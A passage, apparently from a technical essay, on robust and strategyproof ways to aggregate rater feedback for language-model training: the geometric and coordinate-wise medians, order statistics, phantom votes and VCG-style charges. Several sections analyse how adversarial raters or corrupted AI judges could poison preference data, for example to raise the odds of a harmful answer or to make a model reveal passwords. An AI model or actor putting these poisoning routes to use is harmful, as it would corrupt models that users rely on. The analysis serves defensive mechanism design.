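‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖.

Each rater in effect pulls the result toward their own report. Under the mean, the pull grows with distance, so a single distant report can drag the result anywhere. Under the geometric median, every rater pulls with one unit of force, because the slope of the distance to a point is 1 however far away the point is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this as a fairness principle, one vote with a unit force for each voter. An adversary who moves a report further out in the same direction gains little, since the pull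 gets no stronger and its direction hardly changes.

The same picture explains why no minority can take control, even if its members collude. Suppose there are b honest raters and a smaller number a of adversaries. Let Δ be the distance from the honest raters' own geometric median to the furthest honest report. At a point much further away than Δ, all the honest raters pull back in nearly the same direction. At distance D, their combined pull toward the honest median is at least b√(1 − Δ²/D²), while the adversaries can pull away with a force of at most a. The result can't come to rest where the first number exceeds the second, so its distance from the honest median is at most

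Δ / √(1 − (a/b)²).

If 30% of the raters are adversaries, the limit is about 1.11Δ. At 49% it is about 3.6Δ, and it grows without bound as the share approaches one half. Because Δ depends on the furthest honest rater, these limits are reassuring only when honest people broadly agree. A few honest raters with extreme views make Δ large, and the guarantee then allows a minority of adversaries to move the result a long way.

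### Corrupted panels of AI judges

Language models used as judges can fail in ways that resemble poisoning. Some score everything near the maximum, and others return text that the scoring software can't read and records as zero. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a paper by researchers at Amazon Web Services, tested whether a geometric median protects a panel of such judges better than the usual average. The researchers formed four panels of three from 13 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. The panels scored answers from three collections with reference ratings by people or by GPT-4.

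The researchers then corrupted individual scores at rates from 0% to 50%, in four ways. They replaced a judge's scores with zeros, the reverse of the correct scores, random choices between the top and bottom of the scale, or numbers far outside it.

When 30% of the scores were replaced with random extremes, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 on a 0-to-4 scale with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge did worse under the same corruption, with an error of 1.55, even though the panel's models had only 38 billion parameters in total. When the corrupted scores were instead set to zero or reversed, the choice of rule made little difference. With no corruption, the geometric median raised the error by 6.4% at worst and by 0.9% in the median case.

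The wild numbers produced the largest difference. At a 40% corruption rate, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median one of about 9.2, a ratio of 540, but both estimates are useless on a scale from 0 to 4. The geometric median of three judges fails once two are corrupted, which happens for about 35% of answers if each judge independently has a 40% chance of being corrupted. Rejecting every score outside the scale would also remove most of the mean's disadvantage. The 19% improvement is a better guide to what the geometric median adds, because the corrupted scores in that test stayed within the scale.

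Larger panels would make a corrupted majority rarer if judges failed independently. But in these tests the judges' scores were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.71, and the error stopped falling at about three judges. Acharya and colleagues still prefer the geometric median to a trimmed mean because trimming requires a guess about how many reports are bad, which leaves in corrupted scores if it is too low and discards good ones if it is too high.

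These faulty judges count as adversaries rather than strategic raters because they don't adjust their scores to get a result they prefer. The tests can therefore show how well the geometric median withstands corruption, but not how raters with a stake in the result would respond to it.

### A unit of pull, spent wisely

*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) recounts that on a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and no rater can gain by lying. In two dimensions, a rater can sometimes gain by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three raters, to which we add numbers here. One rater reports (0, 0), and another reports a point so far to the right that their pull is always directly rightward. The third rater's ideal point is (0, 3.46).

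Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. If the third rater reports honestly, they cancel at (1, 1.73), which is 2 units from that rater's ideal point. If the rater instead reports (0.5, 4.33), conceding a little on the first dimension and exaggerating the second, the result moves to (1.5, 2.60), only 1.73 units from the ideal.

A factor of 1.15 might be tolerable, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the factor has no upper limit in general. The α-strategyproofness measure described earlier caps the factor at 1 + α, so the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any finite α in two or more dimensions.

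The proof starts by identifying the results a liar can reach. The liar has one unit of pull, so the result can be at a point only if the other raters' combined pull there is at most one unit. The liar can reach any such point by reporting it.

If equal numbers of honest raters are at the four corners of a long, thin rectangle, (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1), where X is large, they disagree sharply about the first dimension and hardly at all about the second. Moving the result sideways, along the first dimension, barely changes the directions of their pulls. Moving it up, along the second, tilts every pull downward, so a small step up meets X² times as much resistance as an equal step sideways. With many raters, the results that the liar can reach form a very flat ellipse, X² times as wide as it is tall.

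An honest rater's unit of pull points toward their ideal point. For some ideal points just outside the ellipse, part of that pull goes into the second dimension, where it has almost no effect. The liar reports a point closer to the line along which the others disagree, which puts more of the pull into the first dimension. For this layout, the largest gain factor approaches (1 + X²)/(2X), which is about 4 when X is 8 and about 50 when X is 100.

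A rater can gain this much only if their ideal point is in a very particular place, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues think such strong incentives are unlikely in practice. They are more worried about everyone lying at once. The best lies shift reports toward the dimension on which people already disagree most, so the reports look more polarised than the raters are. This flattens the ellipse and increases the gain from lying in the next round. Raters might end up fighting over one contested issue, such as a model's politics, and conveying almost nothing about the others.

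### Large groups and uneven disagreement

With many raters, a more useful guarantee is possible. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the other raters' reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. As the number of raters grows, the geometric median becomes α-strategyproof with high probability, for

α = the largest value, over all directions x, of ‖x‖ ‖Hx‖ / (xᵀHx) − 1.

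Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance, taken at the geometric median. It measures how strongly the whole population resists a small move of the result in each direction. If the resistance is the same in every direction, α is 0 and lying gains nothing in the limit. If the strongest resistance is Λ times the weakest, α is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and at most Λ − 1. For example, α is between 0.25 and 3 when Λ is 4, and at least 4.05 when Λ is 100.

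Since α is a ratio, it can stay large while the absolute gain from lying becomes tiny. Each additional rater reduces everyone else's relative influence, so the set of results that a single liar can reach shrinks toward a point. The absolute gain shrinks with it, as the cap on influence requires, but the ratio depends on the shape of that set and need not fall. The absolute gain matters to a rater who weighs it against the trouble of lying, but a rater for whom lying takes no effort will accept any improvement.

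So far we have assumed that the liar cares equally about every dimension. A rater can gain more by lying if they care most about the dimension on which people are most divided, which seems likely for a contested political topic. Suppose there are two dimensions, and the population resists movement along the divided one only one-ninth as strongly as along the other. The formula gives a largest gain factor of 1.67 if the rater weights both dimensions equally, and 4.56 if the rater gives the divided dimension 3 times the weight of the other when measuring distance.

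El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a "skewed" geometric median to counter this. The designer stretches or compresses the dimensions, computes the geometric median in the new space and converts the answer back. The right scaling weakens pulls along the divided dimension, so exaggerating there achieves less, and it gives raters relatively more influence over the other dimensions. If the scaling exactly fits a rater's own priorities, that rater's gain factor approaches 1 as the population grows.

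Changing the scale moves the geometric median, which changes the resistance that the scaling was meant to correct. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable scaling always exists and how to compute it. The guarantee also applies to raters with one particular set of priorities. If some raters care most about accuracy and others about tone, a scaling that removes the incentive to lie for the first group may leave it in place for the second.

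A simulation by El-Mhamdi and colleagues supports the link between uneven disagreement and lying. The researchers drew 500,000 honest reports from a two-dimensional bell curve, which they stretched by varying amounts. They added 5,000 strategic raters with 1% of the voting power, gave them all the same ideal point, chosen to be vulnerable, and searched a grid for the best lie. The more they stretched the curve, the larger the gain factor became. All the strategic raters submitted the same report, so the simulation measures what a coordinated bloc can gain, which is more than any member could achieve alone.

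## Can a median rule make raters honest, and what does it cost?

When the options lie on a line, the ordinary median removes the reward for lying. In the tone example, the reports are 0, 1, 5, 6 and 10, so the median is 5. The rater at 6 wants a slightly warmer tone, but reporting 10 or even 1,000 leaves the median at 5 because this rater's report was already above it. This rater can change the result only by reporting below 5, which makes the tone colder. A report of 3, for example, lowers the median to 3. Similarly, the rater at 1 wants a colder tone but can only make it warmer, as reporting 8 would by raising the median to 6.

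The argument works for any odd number of raters. If the other reports are fixed and the middle two are L and H, the remaining rater can get any median from L to H but none outside that range. A report between L and H becomes the median, a lower one gives L, and a higher one gives H. For the rater at 6, L is 1 and H is 5. Reporting honestly therefore gives a rater the result they like best between L and H.

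Under the trimmed mean, each extra point of exaggeration raised the tone by a third of a point. The median either follows a report exactly or doesn't respond to it at all. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call a rule "uncompromising" if a rater on one side of the result can't move it by taking a more extreme position on that side. They prove that a strategyproof rule on a line must be uncompromising if it adopts any ideal point that all the raters share. The median's abruptness is unavoidable, because an uncompromising rule that responds smoothly to every report must either be constant or always follow a single rater's report.

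### Single-peaked preferences

The argument holds as long as each rater's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that results get worse the further they lie from the rater's ideal point on either side. A rater may still mind a cold tone far more than a warm one. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if that politician's second choice were 70% and third choice 40%.

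Preferences about tone might not always work this way. Suppose a rater likes a very warm model best, can live with a strictly businesslike one, and dislikes anything in between. If this rater's ideal point is 10 and the others report 0, 1, 5 and 6, an honest report gives a tone of 5. Falsely reporting 0 gives a tone of 1, which this rater prefers.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out all the strategyproof rules for preferences that are single-peaked along a known line. Suppose a rule treats all n raters alike and never picks a result when another would suit some raters better and none worse. It is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers the designer chose in advance. With an odd number of raters, a designer who puts half of the fixed numbers at each end of the scale gets the ordinary median. Moulin also proved that under any strategyproof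 rule on such a line, no group of raters can all gain by lying together.

Using the median to keep raters honest sacrifices little here if they care only about distance, because the median minimizes the total distance to their ideal points. In the five-rater example, the total is 15 at the median and 15.6 at the mean. The median does worse when large distances count disproportionately more than small ones, as they do when distances are squared. If 501 raters want a tone of 0 and 500 want 10, the median is 0, and the sum of the squared distances is about twice what it would be at 5. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) cites a result that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better worst case by that measure.

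The median resists adversaries under a different condition, that they control fewer than half of the reports. Even then, it is only guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest reports, which may be wide. An adversary who takes over one of the five reports can push the tone down to 1 or up to 6, even though the rule gives no honest rater a reason to lie. The damage is small only when many honest reports are close to the middle.

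An even number of raters brings back the incentive to lie if the designer uses the common convention of taking the midpoint of the two middle reports. Suppose the rater at 0 drops out, leaving 1, 5, 6 and 10. The midpoint is 5.5, but the rater at 6 can report 7 and get a tone of 6. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simpler case, with two raters whose ideal points are 0 and 1. The first gets a result of 0 by reporting −1.

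When the number of raters is even, the midpoint of the two middle reports is a trimmed mean that keeps two reports, so raters can gain by exaggerating, as they can under any other trimmed mean. Always choosing the lower of the two middle reports restores the guarantee that raters can't gain by misreporting. With thousands of raters, the middle reports will usually be so close that the choice hardly matters, but it can matter on a small panel.

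### Several features at once

The obvious extension to several features is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the reports on each feature, such as warmth or length, separately. With the other reports fixed, a rater can move the result to any point in a box that runs from L to H on each feature. An honest report produces the point in the box nearest to the rater's ideal point. The geometric median, as shown earlier, lacks this property.

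Kim and Roush (1984) prove in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* that medians of this kind are the only option in two dimensions. They consider raters who want the result as close as possible to their ideal point, and rules that treat all raters alike and change continuously with the reports. Such a rule is strategyproof only if, for some choice of axes, it takes the median on each coordinate, possibly with fixed numbers included among the reports as in Moulin's theorem.

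Kim and Roush also found that efficiency is impossible in three or more dimensions, which means that a rule of this kind will sometimes choose a result when every rater would prefer a particular alternative. For example, three raters might have ideal points at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so each wants one feature turned up and the other two left alone. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from every rater. All three would prefer (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is only 0.82 from each of them.

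In two dimensions the loss is modest. Goel and Hann-Caruthers measure it by the total distance to the ideal points, compared with the smallest total that any point could achieve. Three raters at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) are a worst case. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, while the point (0, 1) has a total of 4.47. For an odd number n of raters, the largest possible ratio is

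√2 × √(n² + 1) / (n + 1),

which is 1.12 for three raters and approaches 1.41 as the number grows. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats raters alike has a smaller worst-case ratio.

With d features, the ratio of the total distance to the minimum is at most √d, and *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (2025) outlines a short proof. The coordinate-wise median minimises the total city-block distance, which is the sum of the gaps on each feature. City-block distance is at least as long as the straight line and at most √d times as long. For 100 features, the bound is therefore ten times the minimum total distance.

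Raters must also judge each feature separately from the others. A rater might want short answers without headings, but want headings if the answers have to be long. If the other raters have already made the answers long, this rater does better by claiming to like headings. Border and Jordan prove that if raters' preferences may link features in this way, even slightly, the only strategyproof rules that respect a unanimous wish are dictatorships, in which one rater always gets their ideal point.

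### When raters compare answers

Raters of language models compare answers and do not report ideal points. Kleine Buening and colleagues carry the median over to this setting. In their model, k raters each label n pairs of answers, and the developer fixes the pairs in advance. A list of d numbers, such as warmth and length, describes each answer. Rater i gives each feature a weight, and the value of an answer to that rater is

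weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + … + weight d × feature d.

Raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on these values, and a liar labels as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest social welfare, which is the average value across all raters.

The simplest example has two raters, two features and two answers. Answer A has features (½, ½) and answer B has (¾, 0). The first rater's weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1), so each cares about only one feature. The first rater lies by labelling as if their weights were (1, −1).

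| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first rater | ½ | ¾ |
| True value to the second rater | ½ | 0 |
| Total when both are honest | 1 | ¾ |
| First rater's value after the lie | 0 | ¾ |
| Total after the lie | ½ | ¾ |

With honest reports, a developer who maximises the total chooses A, which is worth ½ to the first rater. The first rater has no opinion about the second feature but pretends to dislike it, because A has it and B doesn't. This lie switches the choice to B, which is worth ¾ to the first rater and nothing to the second, so the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

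The example applies to Pessimistic Social Welfare, one of two published methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine. The other, MaxMin-RLHF, is meant to protect the worst-off rater. It scores each answer by its value to the rater who values it least, then chooses the answer with the highest score. The same lie works against this method when the second rater's weights are (½, ½). The false report makes the first rater appear to be the one worst off under answer A, so the method switches to B.

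The worst case mentioned earlier, in which one liar ruins the outcome, adds a third feature that no rater cares about. Suppose no rater's weights may exceed 1 in overall size. All the raters except the liar put small weights on the first feature, and these add up to 1. Answer A has about 10 units of that feature. Answer B has 0.1 units of the second feature, which only the liar wants, and about 10 units of the third. Honest reports lead to A, for a total value of about 10. If the liar falsely reports a weight of 1 on the third feature, B gets a slightly higher reported total, so the developer picks B and the true total drops to 0.1.

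The lie works only because each honest rater puts a weight of just 1/(k − 1) on the feature they want, while the liar uses the largest weight allowed. If the others felt as strongly as the liar pretends to, their combined weight would be k − 1 and a single lie could not outweigh it. The case still shows that a lie can hurt others far more than it helps the liar, who gains 0.1 while the others lose about 10.

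Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the setting described earlier, noisy raters also gain by exaggerating under ordinary pooled RLHF. For almost any true weights, a rater gains by labelling as if those weights were twice as large, and gains more by tripling them. A larger exaggeration is always better, so there is no best report.

### The price of exact honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no method can make honesty the best choice in every case and still serve the raters well. With k raters, the total value under any strategyproof method can be as low as 1/k of the best possible total.

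The proof turns a method for training on preferences into a voting rule. It uses one prompt with several possible answers and gives each answer its own feature, so raters can value the answers in any way. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. If raters can't gain by lying to the training method, voters can't gain by lying in the corresponding election.

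By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, a deterministic strategyproof method must then be one of two kinds, and both can do badly:

- A dictatorship always picks one rater's favourite. Suppose ten raters include a dictator who likes A best and B almost as much, while the other nine like B best and A least. The method picks A, with a total value of about 1, when B would have given almost 10.
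- A method that only ever chooses between two fixed answers misses any third answer that all the raters want. The total can then be close to 0.

Adding randomness doesn't help. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a randomised strategyproof rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two outcomes. Suppose ten raters all have different favourites but share the same second choice. A lottery that picks one rater and follows their wishes always chooses an answer that this rater loves and the other nine consider nearly worthless, so the total is again about 1, while the shared second choice would have given almost 10. The proof handles the two-outcome rules by including so many possible second choices that a fixed pair of answers will rarely contain the shared one.

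Wojtowicz and colleagues found that pooled RLHF is equivalent to the lottery over raters when raters choose without noise. In that case it is strategyproof, but it also has this loss in the worst case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the finding as a trade-off between incentive compatibility and the quality of the final policy, meaning how the trained model chooses answers. The size of the loss depends on what raters want, and if they all have the same favourite, even a dictatorship gives them the best possible result.

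### Features that move independently

Moulin avoided dictatorship by restricting what raters may want, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do. They assume that the average of each feature of its answers can take any value in a fixed range, say −1 to 1, regardless of the other features, so the possible combinations form a box, or hyperrectangle. If the features are warmth and length, the answers can be warm and long, warm and short, cold and long, cold and short, or anything between.

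In such a box, the best model for any set of weights sets every feature with a positive weight to 1 and every feature with a negative weight to −1, so only the signs of the weights matter. If the developer knows each rater's weights exactly and follows their coordinate-wise median, each feature goes to whichever side the majority prefers, at least with an odd number of raters. The rule is then exactly strategyproof, because a rater who wants more warmth can't get it by claiming to want less, and claiming to want it ten times as much changes nothing.

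The assumption excludes the trade-off that made lying worthwhile in the two-rater example, where the model could get more of the first feature only by giving up the second. With such a trade-off, raters can manipulate the coordinate-wise median too. For example, the model might choose between the same two answers, A with features (½, ½) and B with (¾, 0), for three raters with weights (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The median weights are (0.5, 0.4), which favour A. The first rater prefers B and can get it by reporting a weight of 0 on the second feature, which changes the median weights to (0.5, 0).

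Real language models face trade-offs of this kind. An answer can't be both brief and exhaustive, and a model that refuses dangerous requests more often may also refuse harmless ones more often. A developer could look for features that vary independently, but raters' values might no longer be weighted sums of those features.

Even inside the box, the median stops a lone rater from gaining by lying but doesn't stop raters from colluding. Suppose three raters each give a different feature a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of −0.1. Two of the three raters slightly dislike each feature, so honest reports set all three features to −1, and every rater gets a value of −0.8. If the first two raters agree to support each other's feature, both features go up to 1. Those two raters then get 1 each, while the third gets −1.2. Moulin's theorem rules out such bargains on a single line, but with several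 features raters can trade votes.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

A developer never knows the raters' weights exactly and has to infer them from noisy labels. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, allows for this uncertainty. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, in this case of a rater's weights. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels.
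2. Around each estimate, draw a region of weights that the labels can't rule out. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the rater labels more pairs.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the coordinate-wise median. Collect the medians from all possible picks.
4. Score every possible model by its value under the least favourable of those medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

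The fourth, pessimistic step keeps the developer from choosing a model that looks good only because the labels contain little information about it. The first step requires the developer to know who labelled what and to fit each person's labels separately, whereas the standard pipeline fits one reward model to everyone's labels together.

Pessimism also reintroduces a small reason to lie. Suppose three raters have estimated weights on warmth of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, each uncertain by 0.2 either way. The median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Full warmth could therefore be worth as little as −0.1 and full coldness as little as −0.3, so the cautious choice is a neutral tone, which is worth 0. The middle rater, who wants warmth, can raise their estimated weight to 0.5 by picking the warmer answer more consistently. The median then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the method chooses full warmth.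 With 16 times as many labels, the uncertainty would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and the method would choose full warmth even if the rater answered honestly.

For this reason the guarantee is approximate. Under the box assumption, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i's gain from lying is at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Quadrupling the number of labels per rater roughly halves the possible gain from misreporting. The coverage coefficient κᵢ measures how well the pairs that rater i labelled cover the features a model could have, and lower values mean better coverage. With a single feature such as warmth, κᵢ is 1 if the two answers in each pair differ by 1 unit of warmth, and 10 if they differ by only 0.1. A rater who sees the more similar pairs has to label 100 times as many for the same guarantee.

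Results on learning from a fixed dataset usually require good coverage only of the best model. Here the pairs must cover every model the method might choose, because a lying rater could steer it toward any of them. If the developer needs honesty to be a rater's best choice only when the other raters are honest, the pairs need to cover only the model that honest reports would produce. A rater can't worsen κᵢ by lying, because it depends on the pairs and not on the labels.

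The constant may be large. The proof relies on an estimate of each rater's weights, and the error in that estimate grows with the factor 2 + eᴿ + e⁻ᴿ, where R is the largest reward an answer can have. The factor is about 5 when R is 1 and about 150 when R is 5. Raters with strong preferences pick the same side almost every time, which makes it hard to tell how strong those preferences are.

Kleine Buening and colleagues published the work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It is purely theoretical, so it does not measure how large the gains from lying would be with real raters and a real language model.

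### Does the median serve the raters well?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the loss in average value compared with the best possible model. If everyone is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* is the worst coverage of the best model in any rater's data. The bound also holds if raters lie in whatever way is always at least as good for them as any other report. Such lies never reverse the sign of a weight. They only exaggerate it, as the middle rater did with warmth, and there the lie brought the result closer to what the group wanted.

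The first term is the loss from using a median when the goal is to maximise an average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from uncertainty about the weights, and it grows with the number of raters unless each labels more pairs. If coverage stays the same, halving both terms takes about four times as many raters and 64 times as many labels from each. The true requirement could be much lower, because the factor k may come from the method of proof. On any one feature, the median can't move by more than the largest error in a single rater's weight.

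The first term has a more serious problem. The preprint's proof treats the raters' weights as random draws from one population and assumes that their median approaches their average as k grows. That is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but the stated conditions don't guarantee this symmetry. Suppose a large population has equal numbers of the three types of rater who could gain by trading votes. On every feature, the average weight is about 0.27 but the median is −0.1, so the method turns all three features down. Every rater gets −0.8, while turning all three up would give every rater 0.8. Adding more raters of the same types doesn't reduce the loss.

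The claim that the method converges to the best model therefore seems to need an extra condition, such as symmetry. Without it, the median can favour a majority with weak preferences over a minority with much more at stake. In the earlier admissions example, a coordinate-wise median would probably leave out the Pell Grant too.

### What the bound implies for poisoning

Kleine Buening and colleagues do not analyse poisoning, so any conclusion about it is an inference from their theorems. Their limit on what a rater can gain by lying carries over well, because it holds whatever labels the others submit. An honest rater therefore has little reason to start lying, even if adversaries control everyone else's reports.

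But limiting how much a rater can gain by lying doesn't limit how much damage the lie can do. In the worst case with the irrelevant third feature, the liar gained 0.1 while the total fell by about 10, so a guarantee that no rater can gain more than 0.1 would have held even there. The bound on lost welfare doesn't rule out this kind of damage either, because it covers only raters who are honest or who lie in their own interest, and an adversary may be neither.

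With plentiful data and the box assumption, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so we can roughly estimate what adversaries could do. Suppose 100 of 1,001 raters are adversaries. If the honest raters favor a warmer model over a colder one by 541 to 360, the adversaries can only narrow the vote to 541 to 460. If the honest vote is 496 to 405, they can reverse it to 496 to 505, and the model goes from fully warm to fully cold. They can do the same on every feature where honest opinion is that close. Their labels need not look suspicious, because an honest rater who wanted a colder model would submit similar ones.

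The theorems also assume that raters can't alter the pairs they label, but an adversary with access to the stored data may be able to. If the adversary rewrites the answers so that both sides of every pair are equally warm, the labels contain no information about warmth, and κᵢ becomes unlimited. Swapping the two answers in an honest rater's records while leaving the labels in place reverses the sign of every weight the developer infers for that rater.

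## Why can a rule that rewards honesty still be poisoned?

Strategyproofness removes the reward for lying, but it doesn't limit how far a report can move the result. Order statistics illustrate this. These rules sort the reports and adopt the one in a fixed position, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* explains that every order statistic is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the developer adopts the highest of the five tone reports, which is 10. The rater at 6 finds this too warm but can only leave it at 10 or push it higher. The same is true of the other raters below 10, and the rater at 10 already has their ideal tone, so nobody gains by lying. But an adversary who takes over any one report can set the tone to 1,000 by entering 1,000.

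Suppose the developer adopts the k-th smallest of n reports. If at least k reports are honest, the result can't exceed the largest honest one, so an adversary needs to control n − k + 1 reports to push the result up without limit. Pushing it down without limit takes k reports. An adversary who controls the smaller of these two numbers of reports can therefore move the result without limit in at least one direction.

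| Report adopted | Honest result | Adversaries needed to push it up | Adversaries needed to push it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second lowest | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second highest | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest | 10 | 1 | 5 |

All five rules are equally strategyproof, but one adversary can break the first or the last, while breaking the median takes three. A lopsided rule may still be useful if errors in only one direction are dangerous. If the scale measures how willing a model is to answer risky questions, adopting the lowest report lets one adversary make the model refuse everything, but no adversary can make it more permissive than the most cautious remaining honest rater wants.

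### Fictitious votes

Order statistics are special cases of Moulin's median rules, which add n − 1 fixed numbers to the n reports and take the median. Economists call these fixed numbers phantom or fictitious votes. If there are five raters and all four phantom votes are at the top of the scale, the median of the nine numbers is the highest report. If all four are at the bottom, the median is the lowest report.

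For rules that don't have to be efficient, *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) gives the general form with n + 1 fictitious votes, where n is the number of raters. A developer with five raters could put all six fictitious votes at 4, and the tone would be 4 whatever the raters reported. Nobody could gain by lying or poison the result, but honest reports would have no effect either.

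Fictitious votes spread along the scale give a more useful rule. On a scale from 0 to 10, a developer could put them at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The honest result is 5, as under the ordinary median. An adversary who takes over one report can move it only as far as 4 or 6, whereas the ordinary median could fall to 1. Changing one report moves the middle by at most one place in the order, and the fictitious votes leave no gap wider than 2, so one report can never move the result by more than 2. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* describes this rule as an approximation to the mean. The rule is exactly as strategyproof as adopting the highest report, and it resists poisoning better only because of where the developer put the fictitious votes.

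### Dictators and lotteries

When raters may have any preferences, a deterministic strategyproof method must either be a dictatorship, where one rater decides the result, or choose between two fixed answers. With two fixed answers, an adversary can at worst swap one for the other, which does little harm if the developer has checked both. Under a dictatorship, an adversary who corrupts 10 of 1,000 raters at random has a 1% chance of corrupting the dictator, but an adversary who knows which rater is the dictator has to bribe only that one.

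A random dictatorship picks the deciding rater at random, so an adversary can't know in advance whom to bribe. With 10 adversaries among 1,000 raters and a new draw for each question, the model does what an adversary wants on about 1% of questions. That hardly matters if the adversary wants a warmer tone, but it could matter a great deal if they want the model to reveal passwords.

On average, the lottery is no more robust to a false report than the mean, even though only the mean rewards lying. If an adversary replaces the rater at 0 and reports 1,000, the expected tone under the lottery is 204.4, the same as under the plain mean.

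### Charging raters for their influence

With payments, a developer can choose the result with the highest total value and still make honesty each rater's best choice. *In Defense of Bureaucracy in the Metric Facility Location Problem* (2012) names the standard method, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Under VCG, each rater pays for the loss their report imposes on the others.

Suppose a rater's loss, in dollars, is the squared distance between the tone and their ideal point. The mean minimises the total loss, so the developer adopts 4.4. Without the rater at 10, the mean would be 3, and the other four would lose 9 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 26. At 4.4 they lose 33.84. The rater at 10 therefore pays the difference, $7.84. Other reports would cost this rater more:

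| Report | Tone | Rater's own loss | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 4.4 | 31.36 | 7.84 | 39.20 |
| 15 | 5.4 | 21.16 | 23.04 | 44.20 |
| 38 | 10 | 0 | 196 | 196 |
| 88 | 20 | 100 | 1,156 | 1,256 |

The rater's total cost equals everyone's combined loss minus 26, and the rater can't change the 26. The developer picks the tone with the smallest combined loss, so the rater does best by reporting honestly.

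An adversary who wants a tone of 20 reports 88 and pays $1,156. A company that expects $50,000 in extra sales from a very warm model could push the tone to 114 and still make a profit. The charge makes large attacks expensive, especially when there are many raters. With 1,000 raters, moving the mean 17 points away from what the others would have chosen costs $288,711 instead of $1,156. But the charge deters only people who mind paying, and someone who hijacks a rater's account can make the rater pay. The money also goes to the developer, so the honest raters are no better off. If the developer shared it among the raters according to their reports, the raters might have a new reason to lie.

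### A charge for shaping a language model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this charge to groups that share one model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model of its preferences. The provider then trains the shared model to maximize the total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

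Without a charge, a group that prefers some answers to others and gives every answer at least some value can always gain by underrating its least favourite. Sun and colleagues charge each group the value the other groups would have got from a model trained without it, minus the value they get from the actual model. Both values include the drift penalty. Each group then does best by reporting its size and preferences honestly, whatever the others report, and an honest group never loses by taking part. With the usual drift penalties, any other charge that makes honesty the best choice can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect.

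Computing the exact charge requires one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Using checkpoints saved during the main run requires no extra runs but gives up the strict guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps that guarantee but can produce negative charges.

They tested the charge with Llama-2 7B, a small open language model. In one test, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or its preferences, but the charge was larger than the gain. They simulated both groups with reward models, and the provider chose from a fixed set of blended models. The test therefore shows that the arithmetic works in a realistic setting, but not how people would respond to the charge.

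An attacker willing to pay would give the target answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, and claim the largest group size allowed. If the drift penalty is the usual KL divergence with strength λ, a claimed size of w multiplies the odds of the target answer against any other by exp(w/λ). With w = 7 and λ = 1, the factor is about 1,100. If the other groups had no preference between the answers, a harmful answer that the starting model gave once in a million responses would appear about once in a thousand.

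The attacker also knows the most it could be charged. An honest group never loses by taking part, so the charge can't exceed the value the group claims to get from the model, which is at most 1 per member. Limiting the group's size therefore limits both the attacker's influence and the amount it pays.

### Paying in influence

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward accurate raters with more influence instead. Each rater reports the probability that one answer is better than another. The system trains on a weighted average of these reports, later learns from customers' experience which answer was in fact better, and updates each rater's weight:

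new weight = old weight × (1 − α × the rater's average squared error).

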